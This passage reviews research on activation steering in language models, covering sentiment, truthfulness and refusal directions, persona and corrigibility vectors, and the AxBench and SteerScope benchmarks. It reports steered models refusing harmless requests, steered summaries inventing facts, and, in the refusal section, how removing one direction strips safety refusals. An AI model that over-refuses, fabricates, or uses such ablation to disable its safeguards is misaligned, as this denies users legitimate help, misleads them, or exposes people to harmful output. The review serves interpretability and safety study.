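Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their training texts followed the template "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb]ed it", with either two positive or two negative words in the gaps. They computed a direction from the activations at the adjective using five methods: difference in means, logistic regression, PCA, k-means and distributed alignment search. K-means splits the activations into two clusters without using labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's. Distributed alignment search trains the vector so that patching activations along it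 switches the sentiment of the model's output.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. The table shows how often patching along each direction reversed Pythia 1.4B's prediction, at the best layer for each method. The template reviews used adjectives kept out of training, and the real reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews.

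| Direction | Verdicts reversed, template reviews | Verdicts reversed, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

Every direction easily beat the random one, but performance on the template was a poor predictor of performance on real reviews. On real reviews, the difference in means lost almost four fifths of its effect, while distributed alignment search kept more than half. Patching two or three directions instead of one lowered distributed alignment search's score on real reviews to 49.0% and 39.4% respectively, probably because the extra dimensions fitted peculiarities of the template.

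Removing the direction also had a large effect. Tigges and colleagues took real reviews that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly and projected out the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model apparently gathers a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation after it, much as Marks and Tegmark found for truth.

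One direction accounted for most of the effect in these tests. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues identified the attention components that produce the verdict on template reviews. Patching these components along the sentiment direction alone reversed 58.3% of verdicts, compared with 97% when they were patched along all directions. Tigges and colleagues also doubt that the direction is universal, since it may be the first principal component of several narrower sentiment directions, each used in different tasks.

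### Truthfulness

The next method steers inside attention. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel with their own query, key and value matrices and add their results to the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a probe on every head of LLaMA 7B, the predecessor of Llama 2 7B, to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the main setting:

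x′ = x + ασv̂

Here x is the head's output, v̂ is a truthfulness direction for that head, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. The added term does not depend on the input, so the intervention is equivalent to adding one constant vector per layer.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which people often hold false beliefs. They derived the directions from half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Two fine-tuned language models classified each answer as true or not and as informative or not, and the main score is the product of the true and informative rates. The table compares four directions, each at its best strength. The last column gives the KL divergence from the unsteered model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text. Contrast-consistent search uses no labels and looks for a direction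 along which paired true and false answers get logically consistent scores.

| Direction | True and informative | Multiple choice correct | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 42.3% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The difference in means did much better than the probe weights, as it did in Marks and Tegmark's experiments on Llama 2 13B. The random directions hardly improved the answers, but they also disturbed the model far less (0.02 against 0.27), so they are a poor match for the vector tested. The multiple-choice scores are another reason for some caution, because steering changed what the model wrote much more than it changed which listed answer had the highest probability.

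The effect was larger in two versions of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, with the score rising from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna. Vicuna became more truthful partly by giving less informative answers. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers implies that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%. In a separate comparison on LLaMA 7B, with 5% of the questions available for training, steering scored 43.5%, worked examples in the prompt 49.5%, and the two together 51.4%.

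Li and colleagues also applied the same vectors, with no further tuning, to three other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (quiz questions), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (academic subjects). The gains are modest, but they are good evidence that the vectors do more than reproduce the style of TruthfulQA's answers.

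A single direction did not fully capture truthfulness, even within one head. A second probe, constrained to be orthogonal to the first, still classified answers better than chance. Later methods that cluster the inputs and give each cluster its own direction could therefore improve on a single direction. The choice of heads also mattered, since steering all of them brought the combined score to only 35.4%.

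### Refusal

Chat models learn in training to decline harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that largely controls this behaviour. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones as well. When a prompt asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga, the steered model replied that the information could be dangerous.

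Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing the refusal direction also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, from 61.1 to 52.8. They then used gradient descent to train a different direction, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. Removing the trained direction lowered the score only to 56.7. Across seven models, the trained directions reduced this kind of damage by 40% on average.

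Wollschläger and colleagues then asked whether the refusal direction is unique. They searched for cones, which are sets of directions of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions affected refusal. The weakest directions in a cone did worse as its dimensions increased, and larger models supported larger cones.

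"A single direction" can therefore mean that one direction is enough or that only one exists. Arditi and colleagues showed that one stored direction is enough to change refusal strongly, but infinitely many others do so too. The cones make steering easier, since a vector needn't be exactly right, but they make it harder to interpret that vector as the model's own representation of refusal.

Perpendicular directions need not be independent either. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means. Removing either direction reduced the other's presence in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They proposed a stricter condition called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that roughly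 meet this condition. Each additional one had a weaker effect, but removing several together did more than removing one. However, the directions may be less distinct than the test suggests, because they were all trained on the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues had produced using the difference in means.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including requests that are incomplete, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat it as a human being. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding them had almost the same effect. On a test set where unsteered Gemma 2 9B refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, steering along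 any of the 11 raised both rates above 90%. (The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen 7B, where it left both rates at about half.)

The directions mostly changed how the models refused. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one for humanising requests produced reminders that the model isn't human. Joad and colleagues also reconstructed the directions from sparse autoencoder entries and found a core of entries common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or subject. Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal better than adding them did. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests that should be refused for reasons other than safety.

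A vector can make a model refuse nearly everything without improving its judgement of what is harmful. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a prompt has stopped it from refusing. A label such as "the refusal direction" may therefore refer to either the model's judgement that a request is harmful or the refusal that usually follows.

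### What a steering vector acts through

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how a refusal vector produces its effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a graph whose edges run from the output of one component to the input of a later one. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering, and estimated how much each edge contributed to the change in the next token. When they reset all but the most important edges to their unsteered values, 8% to 11% of the edges were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect.

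They repeated this in the two smaller models for vectors from three methods: the difference in means, training on example answers, and training on preferences between answers. The vectors were not very similar (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42), but the sets of important edges overlapped by about 90% or more, and the edges found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. Random sets of edges twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. Vectors that differ at the edited layer can therefore act through mostly the same edges in later layers, which helps to explain why Braun's vectors could differ so much and still have similar average effects.

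To see which steps inside the layers mattered, Cheng and colleagues held one kind of quantity at its unsteered value while steering the rest of the model. The table gives the share of 100 harmless requests that each model refused when the researchers added the difference in means.

| Held at its unsteered value | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 97% | 98% |
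| Attention proportions | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Attention values | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| The vector's direct effect on the values | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward steps | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Refusal steering evidently works mainly through the attention values, which carry content from earlier tokens, and through the feed-forward layers. It hardly works by changing which tokens a head attends to.

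This gives one reason why a fixed direction can work on many different prompts. If v is added at every position, its direct contribution to a head's output is

c vW

where W combines the head's fixed matrices and c is a positive number set by normalisation. The attention proportions sum to 1, so the direction of this contribution is the same wherever the head is attending. Only c varies with the text. The formula covers only the direct path, though. What later layers do with the result still depends on the input.

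Cheng and colleagues could also set 85–96% of the vectors' entries to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the steering effect. The important entries overlapped between methods more than expected by chance.

### Character traits and vectors with the wrong sign

Researchers have applied the same approach to a model's character. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced Anthropic's persona vectors to monitor and control character traits. Cheng and colleagues cite these vectors as a use of the difference in means and list them among attempts to reduce hallucination, the invention of facts. In 2026 Lu, Gallagher and colleagues introduced the "assistant axis", meant to locate and stabilise a model's default persona.

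Some of the clearest cases of a direction that detects a concept well but steers it badly also involve traits. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, tested three dispositions: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), wealth-seeking and myopia (preferring rewards now to larger ones later). They also tested refusal and truthfulness. The models were Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. In each model they computed a difference in means for every attention head, then steered, one at a time, the heads that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it.

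Some of these vectors consistently had the opposite of the intended effect. One head in Qwen separated wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding its vector made the model less wealth-seeking, and the effect grew with every increase in the coefficient. Torop and colleagues found three inverted vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept and confirmed the pattern on held-out questions. Because they selected the strongest cases, the experiment shows that inversion occurs widely but does not show what share of heads it affects.

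Increasing an activation that detects a concept can reduce a behaviour that the concept normally increases. For example, suppose the model's score for a behaviour is h₁ − 0.5h₂, and the concept raises h₁ by 2 and h₂ by 1. Texts with the concept then score 1.5 higher, and h₂ detects the concept perfectly, but adding 1 to h₂ alone lowers the score by 0.5. A head that partly counteracts what other heads write would behave like this. Cheng and colleagues found a head of roughly this kind in Gemma 2 2B. During refusal steering, it wrote the reverse of the harm-related content that other heads were adding. Torop and colleagues don't establish what causes the inversion in their cases.

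Inverted vectors can be detected without generating any text. Steering a head with an ordinary vector made later heads that also detect the concept respond more strongly to it, while an inverted vector made them respond less. The sign of the average change correctly classified 82% of the 90 vectors as ordinary or inverted.

Inference-Time Intervention picks heads by how well they detect a concept, so it can easily include inverted ones. When Torop and colleagues reversed the vectors that their test flagged, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The largest gain was for corrigibility in Gemma. All three exceptions were in Qwen, including the truthfulness experiment, where the score fell from 0.91 to 0.86. Wrong signs may partly explain why the method's results have been uneven since Li and colleagues introduced it. In some later comparisons it more than doubled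 the unsteered score, and in others it made no difference or did harm.

### From one concept to the next

A direction that passes every control can still fail when the task changes slightly. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) gave small models pairs of facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and asked about one of the people. The activations contained a component for the relation between the two colours, which was largely the same whichever person the question named. Shu removed this component and then added a direction computed from other names. In all three models, this brought the outputs closer to their original values than adding random vectors of equal length or the same direction with its sign reversed did.

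In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same vector, applied at the same layer and strength, had opposite effects in two prompt formats. In one, it helped the model select the colour that belonged to the person in the question, and in the other it hindered that selection. The possible answers were orange and purple in one format and red and blue in the other. Shu attributes the sign of the effect to how strongly the later computation responds to the vector under each combination of facts and question.

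A successful intervention is thus evidence about a particular vector, model, steering method and kind of prompt. Lee and colleagues add that evidence of linear structure for one concept doesn't justify the same claim about another, and that each new model has a new activation space. Researchers regularly replace the models they study, so their evidence doesn't accumulate as it does in physics, where the universe stays the same.

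The published successes are also not a random sample of concepts. Cheng and colleagues chose refusal partly because steering was already known to work well on it. Sentiment appears throughout ordinary text, and models are trained specifically to refuse. Most properties that someone might want to control, such as a fondness for nautical metaphors, are neither that common in text nor the target of dedicated training. Estimating the chance that a fixed direction works for an arbitrary concept requires tests on many concepts not chosen for being easy to steer.

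## Benchmarks that compare direction-finding methods

In January 2025 Wu and colleagues released AxBench, which draws its concepts from a long list rather than using ones already known to work, such as sentiment and refusal. They sampled 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The list consists of machine-written descriptions of entries in Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for these models. Most describe topics or kinds of wording, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations", so AxBench provides less evidence about dispositions such as honesty.

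### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench tests detection and steering separately. For detection, each method uses a passage's activations to score whether a concept is present, and AxBench evaluates these scores against the passage labels using AUROC. Some passages without the concept are deliberately hard because they contain a word associated with it, but in another sense.

For steering, the model answers general instructions while the program adds the vector. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (R) and fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

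3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction is to write a soup recipe. A fluent recipe that mentions the bridge only vaguely gets 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance to the instruction and 2 for fluency, so its score is 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A fluent essay about the bridge with no soup in it gets 2, 0 and 2. The ordinary mean of these marks is 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. AxBench sets the score to 0 here because the score approaches 0 as the relevance mark does. A relevance mark of 0.01, for example, would give a score of 3/101, or about 0.03.

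An answer can therefore score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because the lowest nonzero score is 1, a method that averages 0.24 gave usable answers, meaning those with no zero among their marks, at most 24% of the time.

### Good detectors that steer badly

The table gives Wu and colleagues' averages over the four settings. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and this prompt came before the instruction. In the detection test, "prompting" instead means asking a language model whether the concept is present. LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that learns small edits to the activations at four layers.

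| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
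| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on example answers | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The gap between detection and steering is clearest for the linear probe, which detects concepts as well as the difference in means does but scores less than half as high on steering. This agrees with the earlier two-dimensional example, in which the best direction for detection was a poor one for shifting from one class to the other.

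The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words and used no activations scored 0.914. Two gradient methods scored below 0.5, but they measured only the size of each token's influence on a classifier, not its sign, so the result is weak evidence about gradient steering.

Prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 depends on model size. On Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, prompting scored 0.698 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.633. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, prompting rose to 1.075, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630. The larger model follows written instructions much better, which helped prompting but not the ReFT-r1 vector.

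### What better training changed

The result in the last row of the table turned out to depend more on the training set-up than on the use of a trained vector. In May 2025, Wu and colleagues returned to AxBench to test RePS, their preference-based training method. They also retrained vectors on example answers alone, this time sampling the steering coefficient at random during training and tuning every method with the same number of trial runs. The table compares the resulting vectors with prompting and with BiPO, the earlier preference method.

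| Model and layer | Prompting | BiPO | Example answers | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | not tested | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | not tested | 1.228 | 1.269 |

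Over the four Gemma-2 settings, vectors trained on example answers now averaged 0.65 instead of 0.03, and RePS raised this to 0.72. Most of the improvement therefore came from the sampled coefficient and the tuning, and the new objective added a smaller amount. RePS vectors beat prompting in one setting out of six. (The Gemma-3 scores come from 100 concepts and much longer answers, so they aren't comparable with the others.)

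On the two largest models, the single vector also did better than more flexible edits trained with the same objective. On Gemma-3-27B, the vector scored 1.269, LoRA 0.982 and LoReFT 0.436. Wu and colleagues think a longer search for good settings might help LoRA and LoReFT.

They then used the vectors to suppress concepts, replacing the concept mark C with 2 − C in the scoring. Prompting again did better in ordinary use, scoring 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B against 1.031 for the vector. The order reversed when the user told the model to ignore its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation. In a test with 20 simple rules, prompting fell to 0.275 on that model and the RePS vector scored 0.734. The vector stays in place whatever the user writes, an advantage of fixed directions that the main AxBench ranking doesn't include.

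### Do sparse autoencoders deserve their low rank?

The AxBench result for sparse autoencoders depends on the descriptions of their entries. If a description is wrong, a vector may produce the concept its entry represents and still score zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic descriptions tend towards single words and miss more abstract concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines once the labels improve. They took posts that users had tagged by topic from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the entry was active, then matched the entry with the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags and entries with little estimated influence on the output, and kept the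 50 best matches. At layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, entries matched with tags from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored around 0.6, but not as well as prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen also clamped the chosen entry to a fixed value, whereas the main AxBench results use addition. Clamping is unlikely to explain the gain, since in AxBench it lowered the average from 0.165 to 0.088. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each entry separately too, and they present this as a departure from AxBench. But Wu and colleagues also describe choosing the strength for each concept, so the two methods differ less on this point than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest.

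The LoRA score isn't directly comparable because it comes from the old descriptions. Prompting also improved with the new descriptions, which suggests that they cover easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap to prompting nearly closed on the concept score, the only score that depends on the label. That is good evidence that bad labels caused much of the poor AxBench result. The pipeline is less useful to someone who already has a concept in mind, because it starts with the dictionary and keeps the entries that match a tag well. Someone who wants nautical metaphors may find that no entry fits.

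### SteerScope and the side effects

AxBench measures only two kinds of damage, irrelevance and clumsy language. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, which has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the concept appears, and eleven measure side effects. Besides relevance and fluency, these cover academic knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, strict instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The remaining three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

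The study covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods that edit a single layer all edit layer 20. Yang and colleagues combined eleven side-effect metrics into one score by measuring each loss relative to the unsteered model as a fraction of the metric's range, then averaging these fractions. A score of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of a metric's range.

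Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. The strongest activation method, A-PSR, is trained to imitate the effect of a prompt at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

Equal weights are hard to justify for eleven metrics that measure such different things, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, on both models, no method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. Someone who cares about only one kind of side effect could reach a different conclusion. Users can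 also increase the strength of activation methods, and some of these methods then express the concept more strongly than prompting does, but with more side effects.

The table gives scores for six of the methods on 50 text concepts. In each cell, the first number is for English prompts and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each number is the change from the unsteered model's score in the same language, on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. The last column uses the harmonic mean. HyperSteer uses a separate network to produce a vector from a description of the concept and the model's activations. ODESteer follows a gradient field, so its direction also varies with the input.

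| Method | Model | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2B | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| A-PSR | 2B | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.87 |
| HyperSteer | 2B | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.34 |
| Difference in means | 2B | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.10 |
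| Linear probe | 2B | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.41 | 0.12 / 0.39 | 0.09 / 0.03 |
| ODESteer | 2B | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.23 | 0.17 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| Prompting | 9B | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 1.03 / 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 9B | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 1.18 / 1.13 |
| HyperSteer | 9B | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.91 / 0.70 |
| Difference in means | 9B | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.30 |
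| Linear probe | 9B | 0.23 / 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.35 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| ODESteer | 9B | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.04 / 0.02 |

By AxBench's overall score, A-PSR beats prompting on both models. Its disadvantage appears only when the other side effects count as well.

Yang and colleagues conclude that methods with learned interventions tend to offer a better trade-off than those that compute a direction without training. The table suggests more narrowly that training helps when a method learns from what the model writes, as HyperSteer and A-PSR do. The linear probe and ODESteer are trained to classify activations instead, and they did worse than the untrained difference in means. One exception is a vector trained on example answers, which gained only 0.06 overall on the 9B model.

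On the 9B model, ODESteer's overall gain is 0.04, close to the 0.03 from a control vector made from shuffled labels. This is a weak result for an input-dependent method, though it comes from one implementation at one layer.

### Other languages and fewer examples

When prompts were in languages other than English, most methods still added the concept about as well but reduced relevance and fluency more. On the 2B model, the loss of relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods that had a sizeable effect in English, and the loss of fluency grew for 9. The difference in means added almost as much of the concept as in English, but the damage to its outputs more than doubled, so it kept only 46% of its overall gain. Prompting kept all of its gain. On the 9B model, the difference in means kept 88%. Unlike most methods, FLAS, another method built on a shared network, lost more than half of its effect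 on the concept on the 2B model.

Yang and colleagues also cut the training data from 144 labelled examples per concept to 24. On the 9B model, the overall gain was then 0.71 for HyperSteer, 0.21 for the difference in means, 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.01 for ODESteer. On the 2B model, the difference in means gained only 0.03, and that gain typically varied by 0.04 between sets of 24 examples. HyperSteer has an advantage here because it trains on many concepts jointly. Earlier, about 100 contrast pairs were enough for a stable CAA vector, but these results suggest that 24 examples can be too few.

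### Summaries that invent good news

AxBench mostly tests concepts that have nothing to do with the instruction. Controlling the tone of a summary is closer to ordinary use, and the difference in means looks better at this task. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested it on 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, computing each vector from 100 contrast pairs. The vectors controlled topic, sentiment and reading difficulty in summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

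With a neutral prompt, Llama 3 1B's news summaries had an average sentiment score of −0.08. A prompt asking for an optimistic view raised the score to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 with a coefficient of 1 and 0.79 with a coefficient of 2. In larger models, prompting and steering had about the same effect.

Steering coefficients above 2 damaged the summaries. At first the summaries included made-up facts that matched the vector's concept, such as happy events missing from the source article. With still stronger steering, they repeated words associated with the concept. Sentiment vectors led to more made-up facts than reading-difficulty vectors did, probably because a cheerful summary of a grim article requires cheerful content that the article lacks. Toxicity vectors had almost no effect until the coefficient passed 2, and then mostly produced loops of toxic words. Braun and colleagues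 attribute this resistance to safety training.

AxBench can also give full marks to a fluent answer that mentions the concept and stays on topic, even if its facts are invented. Braun and colleagues warn that the automatic metrics in the summary study may miss subtle fabrications too.

Prompting alone did little harm to quality, and combining it with steering at moderate strength gave the best trade-off between quality and control. For Gemma 3 12B, a steering coefficient of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment as far as a coefficient of 1.5 without one. Steering only the tokens that did not already show the property strongly also reduced the harm to quality, but it weakened control.

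### Results that depend on the model

Most of the numbers so far come from two Gemma-2 models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) took three methods that had worked on a few models and tried them on many more, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

DoLa compares the word probabilities at the last layer with those computed from an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen, without adding a vector. It raised Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32% on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Of nine other models, only Pythia 6.9B improved, from 23% to 26%. Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

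The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and it is added to the activation at one layer. A task vector is the activation at one layer from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation at the same layer for a prompt without examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 36 models and task vectors on nearly as many, using 11 tasks such as finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table gives the share of model and task combinations in which the vector recovered a given part of the accuracy that five examples produce.

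| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are generous because they use the best layer for each combination. Even so, in about a quarter of cases no setting of the function vector recovered half of the accuracy. The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, and Da Silva and colleagues found no feature of the architectures that explained the failures. Task vectors did work reasonably well on all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more. The tasks here are operations like "translate", not attributes like "positive", so the failure rates may not apply to concept steering. Still, the variation between models is a reason not to assume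 that a ranking on Gemma-2 holds for other models.

### The judge, the layer and the average

The AxBench ranking depends mostly on scores from GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues defend using the same judge by reporting a check in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. The people's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the model's. So the judge is about as reliable as a person, but people don't agree very closely on these scores. Averaging over thousands of answers removes random disagreement, but not any consistent preference for one style. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that seemed to match the concept but got a concept score of 0.

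In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and the writer of the training examples that contain each concept, so it may have given higher scores to methods that copied its style. SteerScope used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write the examples, and prompting still finished far ahead of the difference in means, which still finished ahead of the linear probe. The judge's bias is therefore unlikely to explain the broad ranking, although it could affect close comparisons.

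The choice of layer is a more serious concern. In each model, AxBench uses the same two layers for all 500 concepts, and the difference in means scored much higher at the earlier layer (0.297 against 0.178 on the 2B model, and 0.322 against 0.158 on the 9B). SteerScope's layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B, so comparing the two models also compares a late layer with a middle one. Yang and colleagues chose layer 20 because HyperSteer and two other methods had already used it for training and evaluation, not because it suited the difference in means. That method's low score at layer 20 may therefore understate how well it can perform.

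Very different methods can also average 0.24. One method might work perfectly for 12% of concepts and always fail for the rest, while another might work perfectly on 12% of the answers for every concept. The first would be useful to anyone who could tell which concepts it works for.

Because its concept score cannot go below zero, AxBench can also hardly detect anti-steerable prompts, on which a vector pushes the model away from the concept. If the concept is error messages, an ordinary answer about soup scores 0 before steering and would still score 0 after a push in the wrong direction. Reversals show up when the measured behaviour can either increase or decrease. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors with a positive average effect often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples.

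## Effects measured prompt by prompt

Questions with two fixed answers can reveal the pushes in the wrong direction that AxBench's scoring hides. For each possible next token, a model computes a logit, the raw score that it then converts into a probability. If y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ the one that doesn't, the usual measure is the logit difference:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

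The quantity m is the logarithm of the odds of y⁺ against the other answer, so it can rise or fall on every prompt. At m = 0 the answers are equally likely, and at m = 1 the odds are 73 to 27 in favour of y⁺. A vector's effect on one prompt is the change in m from adding it.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured m at seven steering coefficients, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. Because the coefficients are symmetric around zero, the slope is

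S = Σ α m(α) / Σ α² = Σ α m(α) / 7

For example, two prompts might give these logit differences:

| Coefficient α | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

A dataset's steerability is the average of its prompts' slopes. Here it is 0.5, which does not show that one of the two prompts moved the wrong way. Prompt B is anti-steerable, even though y⁺ remains the more likely answer at every coefficient. The share of anti-steerable prompts therefore measures how often steering pushes a prompt in the wrong direction, whether or not the answer flips.

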